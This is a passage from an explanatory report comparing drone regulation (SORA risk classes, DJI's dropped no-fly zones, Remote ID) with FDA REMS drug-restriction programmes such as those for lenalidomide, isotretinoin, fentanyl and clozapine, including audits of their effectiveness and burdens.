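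- The **certified** category covers the most dangerous flights, such as those that carry passengers. Authorities treat these much like ordinary aviation and certify the aircraft and the operator.

The usual risk assessment for the specific category is SORA, the specific operations risk assessment, which an international group of aviation authorities developed. It turns a description of a flight into a list of conditions. The steps below follow version 2.5.

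The operator first finds the ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. A drone up to one metre across, flying at up to 25 metres per second over fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre, starts in class 5. Each step between classes is roughly a tenfold change in the chance that a crash would kill someone, so the operator can lower the class by making a crash less deadly. If most people below are indoors, the class may fall to 4, and a proven parachute could bring it to 3.

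The next step is the air risk class, which runs from a to d and depends on how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft. Low flight in uncontrolled airspace is class b over the countryside and class c over a town. Operators may lower this class too, for example by showing that few aircraft use the area when the drone will be flying.

The ground and air classes together give a level from I to VI. With ground class 3, for example, air class b gives level II and air class c gives level IV. Higher levels have more safety requirements and need stronger proof for each. The requirements cover areas such as the drone's design, maintenance and crew training. The operator must also show that the drone would not escape into a riskier adjacent area.

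In the example, the operator over a town stays at level IV even with the parachute, because the risk in the air now determines the level. Better protection for people on the ground would not reduce the requirements until the operator also reduced the risk in the air. SORA thus gives the operator a reason to address the larger of the two risks, which a flat limit on weight or height can't do.

At SORA's level II, the operator should lose control of the drone only about once in 100 flight hours, and at level IV about once in 10,000. The aim at each level is to keep deaths on the ground to roughly one per million flight hours. By the rule of three, showing the level IV rate by flying alone would take about 30,000 hours without a loss of control. A fleet of 100 drones flying four hours a day would need 75 days, but an operator with two drones would need about ten years at the same daily rate.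 SORA therefore lets operators rely heavily on evidence about design and procedures.

SORA, the European method, does not limit total exposure, because its targets are rates per flight hour. The FAA's permits would also restrict fleet size. SORA fits the conditions more closely to each flight, but it depends more on the operator's assessment being right.

### When DJI removed its no-fly zones

Besides these legal boundaries, many drones had boundaries in their software for more than a decade, though no US law required this. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the consumer drones sold in the United States, introduced no-fly zones in 2013. Its drones would not take off in these zones, such as the area around a major airport, unless DJI unlocked them, and they would stop at the edge if they approached from outside.

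On 13 January 2025 DJI announced that its drones in the United States would instead show a warning, which the pilot could dismiss. It also replaced its own map with FAA data. DJI's main reason was that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, so the operator should make the final decision. It added that the FAA did not require geofencing and now had other tools, including Remote ID, which makes drones broadcast their identity. DJI had made the same change in several European countries in 2024 and reported no evidence of greater risk there.

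The zones in DJI's old system also did not match the legal ones, so a pilot with LAANC approval could find that the drone would not fly, while another could take off without a warning in a place the FAA had closed. Having to ask the manufacturer to unlock a drone in an emergency was a burden for fire and police departments.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, who had helped develop the geofencing, publicly criticised the decision. He argued that automatic limits had contributed significantly to aviation safety and that the pilots who knew least about airspace would be the most affected. The second point seems the best argument for a software boundary. People who understand the rules and intend to follow them gain little from it, and people determined to break them can modify the software or build their own drone. The boundary mostly stops people who don't know they are near an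 airport, and a warning may also stop many of them if they read it.

Four days before the announcement, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting plane over the Palisades fire near Los Angeles, tearing a hole in the wing and putting the plane out of service for several days. The drone weighed about half a pound, which shows that a drone light enough to be fairly safe for people on the ground can still be dangerous to aircraft. The drone's operator had flown it well over a mile towards the fire and lost sight of it, and later pleaded guilty to unsafe operation.

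The collision happened before DJI removed the zones, so it is not evidence that removing them was harmful, though it may be evidence that they gave pilots false reassurance. The FAA had closed the airspace over the fire, but the drone flew into it, and the pilot's lawyers blamed reliance on DJI's geofencing. Geofencing can make pilots less careful about checking legal restrictions, which is dangerous when the software's map is out of date.

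The FAA received 411 reports of drones flying illegally near airports in the first three months of 2025, about a quarter more than in the same months of 2024. That rise is probably too large to be chance, but the new warnings reached users gradually during those months, the number of drones was growing, and a wave of mysterious drone sightings in New Jersey in late 2024 had made people watch for drones more. Witnesses can rarely tell who made a drone, so the reports can't show whether people flying DJI drones in particular became less careful.

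DJI's no-fly zones show how weak a voluntary limit can be. DJI could change the behaviour of drones it had already sold, but no regulator had set the limit or could stop the company from removing it. EU rules don't require manufacturers to go as far as DJI once did. Many drones sold for the open category must warn the pilot about a restricted zone, but they don't have to block entry.

The number of legal boundaries may grow quickly. In May the FAA (2026) proposed a process for operators of fixed sites to apply for drone restrictions around them, if they can show a safety or security need. The agency expects more than 9,000 applications in five years, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Process for Restricting Drone Flights Over Critical Infrastructure*. Some authorised flights could continue inside the zones. Pilots can't be expected to memorise thousands of boundaries, so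 the rule will depend on current maps in their apps, even if no drone enforces the boundaries.

Part 108 would bring back software enforcement for commercial fleets. Drones that fly themselves along planned routes would have to detect when they depart from the plan, and the company would report malfunctions that took them into unauthorised areas. A company that could lose its permit has a much stronger reason to keep that software working than a hobbyist or a manufacturer does.

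### What Remote ID adds

Under Remote ID, a drone broadcasts its identifying number, position, height and speed by radio, and most drones also broadcast the pilot's position. The FAA has enforced this requirement since March 2024 for drones that must be registered, including every drone flown under Part 107. Anyone nearby can read the signal with a suitable phone, but only the authorities can match the number to an owner.

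The signal therefore makes a legal boundary easier to enforce after someone has crossed it. A police officer near an airport can use it to find the pilot, who may be half a mile from the drone. But someone has to be within its limited range to receive it, and a pilot who intends harm can switch it off or fly a drone without it. Recreational drones of 0.55 pounds or less are exempt, and the one that hit the firefighting plane was about that weight.

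Remote ID could also have been used to count drone flights. The FAA first proposed that drones send their data over the internet as well, which would have allowed central logging of flights. It dropped that requirement from the final rule after objections, many of them about privacy and cost, so the agency can count reports of drones near airports but not the flights that caused no trouble.

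## How the FDA restricts who may prescribe and dispense a drug

For several dozen drugs, the FDA decides which doctors may prescribe the drug, which pharmacies may dispense it and what must happen before a patient receives each supply. It does not cap how many people may take a dangerous drug, whereas the FAA limits drones mainly by weight, place and number.

### From thalidomide to the 2007 Act

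Once the FDA approves an ordinary drug, any licensed doctor can prescribe it. In 1992 the agency adopted a rule for drugs that work but are too dangerous to prescribe this freely. The rule, *Approval with restrictions to assure safe use* in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the FDA limit distribution to certain facilities or specially trained doctors, or make it depend on a medical procedure such as a test. The limits must be proportionate to the specific danger.

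Companies sold thalidomide as a sedative in dozens of countries around 1960, and more than 10,000 children had severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, because their mothers took it early in pregnancy. The FDA did not approve the drug until 1998, when it allowed its use for a painful complication of leprosy on condition that the manufacturer, Celgene, register every prescriber, pharmacy and patient. In 2005 the FDA approved lenalidomide, a chemical relative that Celgene developed for blood cancers, with a similar programme called RevAssist. The FDA said the programme was meant to prevent any fetal exposure to the drug.

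Congress gave such programmes a general legal basis in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which created the risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). The Act came three years after the painkiller Vioxx left the market over heart attacks, and it let the FDA restrict drugs already on sale as well as new ones. Older programmes moved into the new system, and in 2010 the FDA approved a REMS for Revlimid (lenalidomide) that kept RevAssist. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development, Second Edition*, a textbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, notes that adjusting a REMS is easier than withdrawing a drug.

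### What the FDA has to find first

According to the statute on govinfo, the FDA must consider six factors when deciding whether a drug's benefits would outweigh its risks without a REMS: the seriousness of the disease, the expected benefit, the length of treatment, the known or possible side effects, whether the drug is a new chemical, and the expected number of users. The number of users therefore affects whether the FDA restricts a drug, but the agency does not cap it. To impose a REMS on a drug it has already approved without one, the FDA needs new safety information, and the manufacturer then normally has 120 days to propose a programme.

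A REMS may consist of little more than a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The FDA may add elements to assure safe use (ETASU), which restrict prescribing, dispensing or use, only if the drug is effective but associated with serious harm. The agency must also determine that it could not approve the drug without these elements, or would withdraw it without them. If it first approved the drug without ETASU, it must also find that lighter measures such as leaflets and letters are not enough.

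Taken literally, this means the FDA must consider unrestricted sale worse than no sale at all. That is hard to accept for a drug like lenalidomide, which prolongs the lives of people with cancer, most of whom are too old to become pregnant. It is easier to accept as a judgement about what the FDA would allow than as a calculation of lives saved and lost.

The statute also requires the restrictions to match the specific risk on the drug's label and not to be "unduly burdensome on patient access". In judging that burden, the FDA must pay particular attention to people who have life-threatening diseases, live far from health care or have functional limitations. As far as practicable, the restrictions must also resemble those on drugs with similar risks and fit how pharmacies already work. Within 30 days of imposing a restriction, the FDA must publish an explanation of how this will reduce the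 risk.

### The six elements

The FDA may combine any of these six requirements:

- Doctors who prescribe the drug need particular training, experience or certification.
- Pharmacies and clinics that dispense it need certification.
- Patients may receive it only in certain settings, such as hospitals.
- Nobody may dispense it without evidence of safe conditions, such as a laboratory result.
- Doctors must monitor each patient in a specified way.
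- Each patient must join a registry.

To protect rural patients, Congress requires that willing providers in very thinly populated areas be able to get certified, and that prescribers there be able to train online or by mail at a reasonable cost.

The FDA fits the elements to a drug's particular danger, as it did with Zyprexa Relprevv, an injection for schizophrenia. After fewer than 1% of injections, patients become deeply sedated or delirious, and in clinical studies this happened within three hours. The FDA therefore allows the injection only in certified facilities that can watch the patient for at least three hours and treat a reaction. Because the risk is the same at every injection, the wait applies even to patients who have had many injections without a reaction.

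The FDA has used ETASU for treatments as different as the antipsychotic clozapine, the acne drug isotretinoin, fast-acting fentanyl, the abortion pill mifepristone and CAR-T, a cancer therapy made from a patient's own immune cells.

### One prescription for lenalidomide

Suppose a 40-year-old woman has multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and her doctor wants to prescribe lenalidomide. The doctor must already be certified by the Lenalidomide REMS, the programme that covers the brand-name drug and its generic copies. The doctor explains the risk of birth defects, they both sign an agreement, and the programme enrols her in a category for patients who could become pregnant. Men are in a different category. They take no pregnancy tests, but they must use condoms because the drug passes into semen.

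A woman who could become pregnant needs two negative pregnancy tests before she starts lenalidomide. The label in NDCList's *Lenalidomide Capsule* also requires her to use two forms of contraception, or abstain from sex with men, during treatment and for four weeks afterwards. She is tested weekly in the first month and then every two to four weeks, according to Mahesri, Sarpatwari and colleagues, who studied whether patients follow this schedule. That makes 18 to 30 tests in the first year.

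Before each prescription for a patient who can become pregnant, the doctor reports her pregnancy test result to the programme and confirms that she has received counselling. The patient also answers a survey about the risks and her precautions. If the answers raise no concerns, the programme issues an authorization number. Otherwise, it flags the request, and someone has to resolve the problem before treatment can go ahead. The number is valid for seven days from the date of her pregnancy test. For patients who cannot become pregnant, it is valid for 30 days from the date of issue.

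The doctor writes the authorization number and the patient's risk category on the prescription, which may cover no more than 28 days. Refills and telephone prescriptions are not allowed, so every month of treatment requires a new authorization.

She takes the prescription to a certified pharmacy. There, according to the pharmacy guide to the Lenalidomide REMS, a trained counsellor goes through a checklist with her. The pharmacist then gives the programme the pharmacy's identity, the authorization number and the strength and quantity of the capsules. The programme returns a confirmation number, valid for 24 hours, without which the pharmacist may not dispense the drug. Because she could become pregnant, the pharmacy has to ship the capsules the same day or hand them to her within 24 hours. She therefore gets them little more than a week after a negative test.

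The pharmacist may fill a patient's next prescription only when she has seven days of capsules or fewer left. She can never have more than about five weeks' supply at home, so the drug would run out within that time if the programme stopped authorizing her treatment. The pharmacy keeps a running inventory, takes back unused capsules and may not transfer stock to another pharmacy without the programme's permission. A pharmacist who learns of a suspected pregnancy must report it to the programme within 24 hours.

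Even together, these steps cannot rule out a pregnancy during treatment. A woman who conceives the day after a test may take the capsules for up to four weeks before the next one. Testing can keep a pregnant woman from starting the drug and can shorten an exposure, but preventing exposure during treatment depends on contraception, which nobody at the pharmacy can check.

On 23 November 2026 the FDA told the makers of thalidomide, lenalidomide and the related drug pomalidomide to ease these programmes. According to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), doctors will be able to let some patients take pregnancy tests at home. Patients will no longer fill in a survey before starting treatment, and women who cannot become pregnant will no longer fill one in every six months. The number of tests stays the same, and the pharmacy will still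 need a confirmed negative result. Home testing saves ill patients a trip to a clinic every few weeks, but the doctor may have to rely on the patient's own report of the result.

### The control point and the records

The restriction is enforced at the pharmacy, which can't dispense capsules without a confirmation number. The programme's central database, rather than the pharmacist, checks whether the woman's tests are recent enough. Drone flights near airports are approved automatically in a similar way, but a drone pilot can ignore the limit, while a patient can't get capsules without an authorization number.

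The patient can still miss a test or share the capsules, but because of the 28-day limit she must go through the checks again every month to get more.

The manufacturers hold the records. Celgene ran the database for all the makers of lenalidomide under a contract between them, and its parent company, Bristol Myers Squibb, has since taken over that role, though each manufacturer remains responsible for its part. The FDA receives reports drawn from the database, so it depends on the companies for most of what it knows, much as California's regulators depended on Cruise for the video of its crash. The FDA is less dependent than they were, because doctors and pharmacies also keep records and anyone can report a pregnancy directly to the agency.

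### Reports to the FDA

By law, the manufacturer must assess a REMS 18 months after its approval, again by the three-year mark, and again in the seventh year. The FDA can ask for assessments more often. After the third year, it can drop them if it decides that the manufacturer has identified the drug's serious risks and is managing them adequately.

For lenalidomide, the FDA's *Supplement Approval* letter of March 2023 sets out what the reports must contain. The companies must give the number of pregnancies, with the outcome of each and an analysis of its cause. They must also report how many authorization numbers the programme issued and flagged, how often a flag delayed treatment, and the average, shortest and longest time it took to resolve a flag. The reports must list failures of the system, such as prescriptions from uncertified doctors, shipments to uncertified pharmacies and cases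 in which a pharmacy skipped the confirmation step.

These reports are better than those most regulators get about robotaxis, because the companies count both authorizations and pregnancies, so the FDA can calculate a rate. The figures on delays also show the agency part of the restriction's burden on patients, although they exclude anyone whose doctor chose another drug to avoid the paperwork.

The reports are less useful for judging whether the programme works, because almost every patient who takes lenalidomide in the United States goes through it, which leaves no comparison group. If very few women become pregnant, that may be because of the checks or because the women knew about thalidomide and were careful. The count could also be too low, because a patient may not report a pregnancy.

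Outsiders have seen little of this evidence. According to the Pink Sheet's *Drug Safety*, the FDA has proposed publishing summaries of the assessments, partly to help companies design better programmes.

### Enforcement

The legal duty to comply falls on the manufacturer. The FDA does not license doctors or pharmacists, so it applies a REMS to them through the manufacturer, which can refuse to supply anyone who breaks the rules. The lenalidomide manufacturers must have a written plan for dealing with violations, including criteria for decertifying pharmacies, and must tell the FDA how many pharmacies have been decertified. They also audit pharmacies and report how many audits they were supposed to do and how many they did. In April 2026 the FDA recommended that Bristol Myers Squibb submit its audit and violation plans for review within 60 days.

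A manufacturer that fails to comply is selling a misbranded drug, which is illegal, and the FDA can seek civil penalties. The initial penalty is up to $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and the total can reach $10 million in a single case if the company continues after a warning. In 2017 Novo Nordisk paid $58.65 million to settle US government claims about its diabetes drug Victoza. The government alleged that the company's sales representatives had played down the cancer warning that the drug's REMS required the company to give doctors. That REMS required only communication and had no ETASU.

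Making the company responsible is practical because the FDA has to supervise a few manufacturers rather than thousands of doctors and pharmacies. But it also gives the company a conflict of interest, since removing a pharmacy means losing a seller of its drug, and the company must report failures in its own system to the FDA.

### Changes to a programme

A manufacturer may propose a change to its REMS at any time but must give reasons. The FDA can also demand one, either because the drug's safety requires it or to reduce the burden on the health system. The manufacturer usually has 120 days to respond, and the FDA then has 180 days to decide, or 60 for minor changes. If the agency misses its deadline, the existing programme stays in force.

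Even uncontroversial changes tend to be slow. In October 2025 Bristol Myers Squibb proposed to align the wording of the lenalidomide programme with that of the thalidomide and pomalidomide programmes, and to clarify the audit rules. The FDA approved the changes 179 days later. An earlier modification, which mainly replaced Celgene's name with Bristol Myers Squibb's and moved the website, took 147 days. If both sides use all the time the law normally allows, the lighter rules the FDA announced in November 2026 could take until September 2027 to reach patients.

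If a manufacturer disagrees with an element of a drug's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), it can ask the Drug Safety Oversight Board, whose members are all federal employees, to review it. The board can review the details of a REMS but not the FDA's decision to require one, and it only makes recommendations.

### Generic manufacturers

When several companies sell the same drug, having a separate programme for each would give doctors a good reason to prescribe something else. Generic makers can join the original manufacturer's programme or run their own if it achieves the same level of safety. The FDA can require a shared programme if it decides that no separate one would be adequate. Before 2019, generic makers had to share a programme unless they had a waiver. The makers of lenalidomide have shared one since May 2021.

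Restricting supply can also help a company keep out competitors. A generic maker needs samples of the original drug to show that its copy is equivalent, and some brand-name manufacturers refused to sell them, citing their restricted programmes. In response, Congress clarified in 2019 that supplying such samples does not violate a REMS. The law also forbids manufacturers from using ETASU to block or delay approval of a generic, and the FDA repeats this prohibition in its letters to Bristol Myers Squibb.

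Lenalidomide had a volume cap for several years because generic makers, to settle patent lawsuits, agreed to sell only limited quantities until the end of January 2026. The cap was unrelated to safety. *Volume Restrictions and Access to Pharmaceuticals* (2026) found that the share of Medicare drug plans covering only the generic rose from 19.7% in 2023 to 82.1% in 2025, so more patients came to depend on the limited supply. A patient who met every condition of the REMS could still have trouble getting the drug because of these settlements.

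### Full approval with no end date

A Part 555 exemption for a car expires, but a REMS stays in force until the FDA changes or ends it. NHTSA was unsure how well Zoox's cars would drive, whereas the FDA restricts lenalidomide because it is confident about the danger. Thalidomide causes birth defects in humans, and lenalidomide caused limb abnormalities in monkeys.

A REMS restricts a drug's use but is not provisional by design, since it normally accompanies full approval. Iberdomide, a newer relative of lenalidomide, has both a REMS and a provisional approval. In August 2026 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for myeloma that has come back or stopped responding to treatment. In the trial, sensitive tests found no remaining cancer in 41% of patients on the iberdomide combination, compared with 21% on an existing one. That result makes longer survival likely but does not prove it, so the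 FDA can withdraw the approval if later evidence does not confirm the benefit. The REMS is there to prevent exposure during pregnancy, and it will stay if later evidence is good and the approval becomes full.

The number of REMS has changed slowly over the past decade. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an article for family doctors, counted about 75 in late 2014, of which 39 had ETASU and the rest only provided information. RAPS's *FDA officials discuss REMS transparency efforts* (2024) put the number at 67, citing the FDA's public dashboard. The proportion with ETASU is probably well above half now, because the FDA has ended many of the information-only programmes.

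By the 2024 count, the FDA had approved 312 REMS, of which nearly four in five had ended. That share overstates how temporary the system is, because many of the ended programmes consisted only of a leaflet. The Pink Sheet's *Declaring Victory* describes how the agency ended dozens of these together after it changed its policy on when a leaflet needs a REMS. It did so without having learned anything new about the drugs.

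The law sets no threshold of evidence for removing ETASU. The FDA sends the manufacturer a release letter when it decides the drug's benefits would outweigh its risks without the programme. It can also remove one part and keep the rest. PharmaNow's *FDA removes ERA embryofetal toxicity REMS requirements post market pregnancy data* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the FDA dropped the pregnancy-related requirements for a class of drugs that treat high blood pressure in the lungs and some kidney diseases, because it judged the label was now enough. For two drugs in the class, bosentan and sparsentan, it kept the controls against liver damage.

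## What drug restrictions achieved, what they cost and how they ended

For most risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS), the FDA has not had the data to tell whether the restrictions reduce harm.

### What the auditors found

*FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), a report by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, examined the FDA's own reviews of 49 programmes. The FDA had concluded that seven of them met all their goals. Only one of those seven was among the 19 programmes with elements to assure safe use (ETASU), the rules that restrict prescribing, dispensing or use.

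| Strictest part of the programme | Met all goals | Missed at least one | FDA could not tell | FDA gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet for patients | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Communication with doctors | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| ETASU | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| All 49 programmes | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 |

The most common failure was that patients or doctors knew too little about the risk, so a missed goal did not necessarily mean that patients had come to harm. The 17 programmes that the FDA could not judge are more worrying. In eight, the manufacturer had left out information, in five its surveys were too poor to use, and in three its report came too early to show anything.

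Twenty-three of the 49 manufacturers' reports lacked something the FDA had asked for. One company did not report how many pharmacies it had barred for breaking the rules, or how much of the drug it had shipped compared with what patients had ordered. The FDA had no power to punish a company for such gaps. Of 22 problems its reviewers had noted in earlier reports, 19 recurred in the next ones.

The law also required the FDA to evaluate the ETASU of at least one drug every year. By the end of 2011 it had evaluated only the ETASU of the acne drug isotretinoin, and it had no comparison figures on the drug's use before the restrictions.

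### Fentanyl for the wrong patients

Some fentanyl products act within minutes because patients absorb them through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden bursts of cancer pain in people who already take opioids around the clock. Any dose can stop the breathing of someone not already taking opioids this way. From 2012 an FDA safety program, called a REMS, required doctors and pharmacies to be certified and patients to sign an agreement.

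In *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (*JAMA*, 2019), Rollman, Heyward and colleagues examined how this programme worked. They obtained 4,877 pages of FDA documents through a freedom of information request, including the manufacturers' reports on the programme's first five years and the agency's replies.

In the manufacturers' surveys after one year, between 86% and 91% of the pharmacists, prescribers and patients who responded knew that people without opioid tolerance must not take these products. But the companies closed each survey at about 300 responses, and over five years only 4% of the pharmacists and 6% of the prescribers they contacted took part. Nobody checked whether the people who responded resembled those who did not.

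Most doctors answered survey questions correctly, but insurance claims indicated that many patients still received the drug when they should not have. In the fourth year, 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51%, had not filled an opioid prescription that would have made them tolerant in the week before. In the fifth year the share ranged from 35% to 55%, depending on the product. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) gives 42% for the fourth year. Claims can overstate the problem, because they miss opioids that patients paid for in cash or received in hospital, and the FDA asked the companies to validate their method. But these gaps would have to be very large for the programme to have succeeded.

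The FDA's replies mostly asked for more data. Its main early change made the requirements looser, after the manufacturers and some doctors complained that the rules restricted clinical judgement. Doctors had been signing the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant", and the FDA let them confirm instead that they understood the definition of tolerance. In 2014 the agency asked for a way to track improper prescribing, in 2015 for an analysis of claims and in 2016 for a more detailed one. Its comments usually arrived eight to ten months after a report, when the next report was almost due. In December 2017 it concluded that the programme was not meeting its overall goal.

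The companies had a written plan for investigating and removing doctors who broke the rules. In five years they reported no case of a doctor prescribing to a patient without opioid tolerance, and removed nobody for it. They had a financial reason not to investigate closely. In 2019 a federal jury convicted executives of Insys, which made the fentanyl spray Subsys, of conspiring to bribe doctors to prescribe it.

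Even the total amount prescribed hardly changed. Prescriptions to Medicare patients fell in the programme's first year but had nearly returned to their earlier level by the end of 2014, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate*.

In December 2020 the FDA approved a much stricter version. Doctors now had to document tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and every outpatient had to join a registry. The FDA had little time to see whether the new rules worked, because manufacturers stopped making the products in September 2024, though the FDA had not asked them to. By then fewer than 150 patients were still using the products, according to the FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* (2024).

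A looser programme for long-acting opioids, such as OxyContin, relied on voluntary training for doctors and aimed to reduce addiction, overdose and death. The 2020 audit found that the FDA could not separate the programme's effect from that of the many other measures against opioid misuse. In 2018 the agency changed the goal to educating prescribers. That is easier to measure, but the fentanyl surveys suggest that it is a poor indicator of what doctors do.

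### Pregnancies under iPLEDGE

Isotretinoin, once sold as Accutane, can cause severe birth defects even after a short exposure. Its programme, iPLEDGE, is the largest REMS, with more than 300,000 new patients a year. The rules resemble those for lenalidomide, including monthly pregnancy tests and an authorization from a central database for each month's supply.

The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023) counts between 182 and 189 pregnancies in each of five reporting periods from March 2017 to December 2021, or roughly one per 1,000 patients who received the drug and could become pregnant. Pharmacies dispensed at most 2 in 10,000 prescriptions without authorization. The FDA concluded that the program, iPLEDGE, had met its goals.

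The *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), from the manufacturers' group IPMG, reports that testing caught at least 516 pregnancies before treatment in 16 years. These women had a negative first test and a positive second one about a month later, so the second test kept them from starting isotretinoin. The programme is less effective once treatment begins. Most of the women who became pregnant conceived while taking the drug, typically about 16 days before they stopped. A few had used capsules left over from an earlier course.

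None of this shows how many pregnancies iPLEDGE prevented, because that depends on how many the same patients would have had without it. IPMG offers two comparisons, one of which is the rate of unintended pregnancy among all American women aged 15 to 44, about 45 per 1,000 a year. But isotretinoin users would have a lower rate even without any database, because a course usually lasts only some months and they have just been warned about birth defects.

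IPMG also compares iPLEDGE with Canada, where doctors are supposed to require written consent, two negative pregnancy tests and two forms of contraception, but no system checks that they do. It cites a study of 59,271 Canadian patients as showing 16 to 24 pregnancies per 1,000 during treatment. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, which summarises the same study, gives 3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000 during treatment, and 24.9 only when follow-up lasts up to 42 weeks. IPMG's figure therefore seems to include many pregnancies that iPLEDGE would not count, because iPLEDGE follows patients for only about a month after treatment.

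Another source makes the US programme look no better than its foreign counterparts. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* found between 3.5 and 6.7 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users in Germany. It cites a US range of 3.3 to 6.5, based on side-effect reports to the FDA from 1997 to 2017. That is several times the rate in iPLEDGE's own registry. The registry may miss women who leave the programme without telling anyone, while the FDA reports may include duplicates and cover nine years before iPLEDGE began in 2006. The true rate could lie anywhere between the two.

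Comparing the years before and after a restriction has a different weakness, because a new programme also changes how many cases people report. Reports of pregnancies on isotretinoin peaked at 768 in 2006, and after 2011 they settled at between 218 and 310 a year, according to the Harvard Gazette. The peak was probably due in part to iPLEDGE's new reporting system. Under an earlier programme, SMART, exposed pregnancies went from 127 in the year before it began to 120 in its first year, while prescriptions fell by 23%, according to the Pink Sheet's *Accutane Pregnancy Exposure May Have Increased Under Risk Management Plan, FDA Says*. Reported pregnancies per prescription therefore rose by about 23%, either because more pregnancies occurred per prescription or because more of them were reported.

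One study avoided much of this by comparing SMART with iPLEDGE in the medical records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health system in California. It found 29 exposed pregnancies in 9,912 courses of treatment. Later articles give conflicting accounts of the result. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* reports a significant fall under iPLEDGE, whereas *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* states that comparative data suggest no significant reduction. With only 29 cases divided between two programmes, the study could at best have detected a fall of half or more in the rate.

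The FDA could avoid these problems by introducing or lifting a rule in some states a year before others. Patients with and without the rule would then be covered by the same reporting system at the same time. A REMS usually applies to the whole country from its first day, so the agency can count the remaining harm but can't measure how much the REMS prevented.

The counts allow a rough estimate of the burden of individual rules. A patient who misses the seven-day window for collecting a first prescription has had to wait at least 19 days from the last pregnancy test before trying again. Between 15% and 20% of patients who could become pregnant missed the window, and over five reporting periods 12 pregnancies were found during the wait. The FDA's figures imply at least a million such patients in that time, so the rule delayed more than 10,000 treatments for each pregnancy found. Some people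 would accept those delays, given the severity of the birth defects, but most of the delayed patients were not pregnant and had only been late to the pharmacy.

### Clozapine and its blood tests

Clozapine is the most effective drug for schizophrenia that does not respond to other treatment, and it reduces suicidal behaviour. By most estimates, it causes severe neutropenia in just under 1% of patients. This is a collapse in the white blood cells that fight bacteria, and it can make an ordinary infection fatal. Several patients in Finland died this way in 1975, and many countries withdrew or restricted the drug.

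When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it required regular blood tests, a rule doctors summed up as "no blood, no drug". In the first five years, the manufacturer's registry recorded 382 cases of agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells, and 12 deaths from it among 99,502 patients. Based on experience before the registry, about 149 deaths would have been expected. The difference is unusually good evidence that monitoring saves lives, although the expected number came from small early samples.

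According to the FDA (2025), the risk of severe neutropenia from clozapine is greatest in the first 18 weeks and never falls to zero. The label calls for weekly tests for six months, tests every two weeks for the next six months, and monthly tests after that. Over ten years a patient has about 147 tests, nearly three quarters of them after the first year, when the risk is lowest. Under the REMS, a late test or a missing form could stop the supply even for someone who had taken the drug safely for decades.

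Until 2015 each manufacturer of clozapine kept its own registry, so a patient who changed brands could move from one registry to another. In September 2015 the FDA approved a single shared programme, then postponed its certification deadlines because of problems at the launch, according to the FDA's *Information on Clozapine*.

### Two databases fail in 2021

The next redesign went worse. Pharmacies had been checking patients automatically through the network that handles insurance claims. From 15 November 2021 they had to use a website or a call centre instead, and doctors had to submit a new form for each outpatient every month, according to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Callers quickly overwhelmed the call centre. On 19 November the FDA announced that it would not act against pharmacists who dispensed clozapine without an authorization. Enforcing the check had become more dangerous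 than skipping it, because people who stop clozapine suddenly can relapse into severe psychosis.

The FDA never returned to full enforcement. The restriction on clozapine stayed formally in place for more than three years while the agency chose not to enforce part of it.

The iPLEDGE database failed in December 2021, a month after the clozapine launch, when IPMG moved the programme to a new supplier after the previous one left at fairly short notice. The old system's encrypted passwords could not be transferred, so doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in, and the new call centre received far more calls than it could handle. Patients who had met every condition went without their prescriptions. In IPMG's own survey, prescribers' satisfaction dropped sharply in early 2022 and recovered by that autumn.

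Because nobody can get the drug without the central database, a software problem can cause a national shortage. Waymo's reliance on remote staff caused a similar failure during a power cut in San Francisco. The FDA could reduce the risk by requiring a fallback before a launch, such as letting pharmacists rely on a recent paper test result when the database is down.

The iPLEDGE outage led the FDA to review which of the programme's rules were worth their burden. The Pink Sheet's *iPLEDGE REMS* reports that an advisory committee supported easing some of them in March 2023 but wanted more data from the manufacturers, including on why patients did not join the pregnancy registry. That November the FDA told the manufacturers to drop the 19-day wait and to allow home pregnancy tests during treatment. Its reviewers had advised against home tests earlier in the year because some patients had falsified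 the results.

### How the FDA ended the clozapine programme

By 2023 the FDA was also re-evaluating the clozapine REMS. It asked whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and to what extent they tested their patients' blood. The agency reviewed the literature and its database of side effects, and worked on studies with Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the Department of Veterans Affairs and its own Sentinel network, which analyses insurance and medical records. Together the studies covered 20 years and several kinds of health care.

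The drug turned out to be about as dangerous as before, but medical training, guidelines and hospital routines now included the blood tests. On 19 November 2024 an advisory committee voted 14 to 1 that doctors no longer needed to document the results in the REMS, and by the same margin that the programme's training was unnecessary. Members still wanted doctors to do the tests.

Patients and relatives told the committee that the programme sometimes kept people from getting clozapine. The companies' data could hardly have shown this, because the companies had surveyed prescribers already in the programme. Committee members and patient advocates argued that the FDA and the manufacturers should also have questioned doctors who did not prescribe clozapine and patients who did not take it, according to the Pink Sheet's *Beyond The REMS*.

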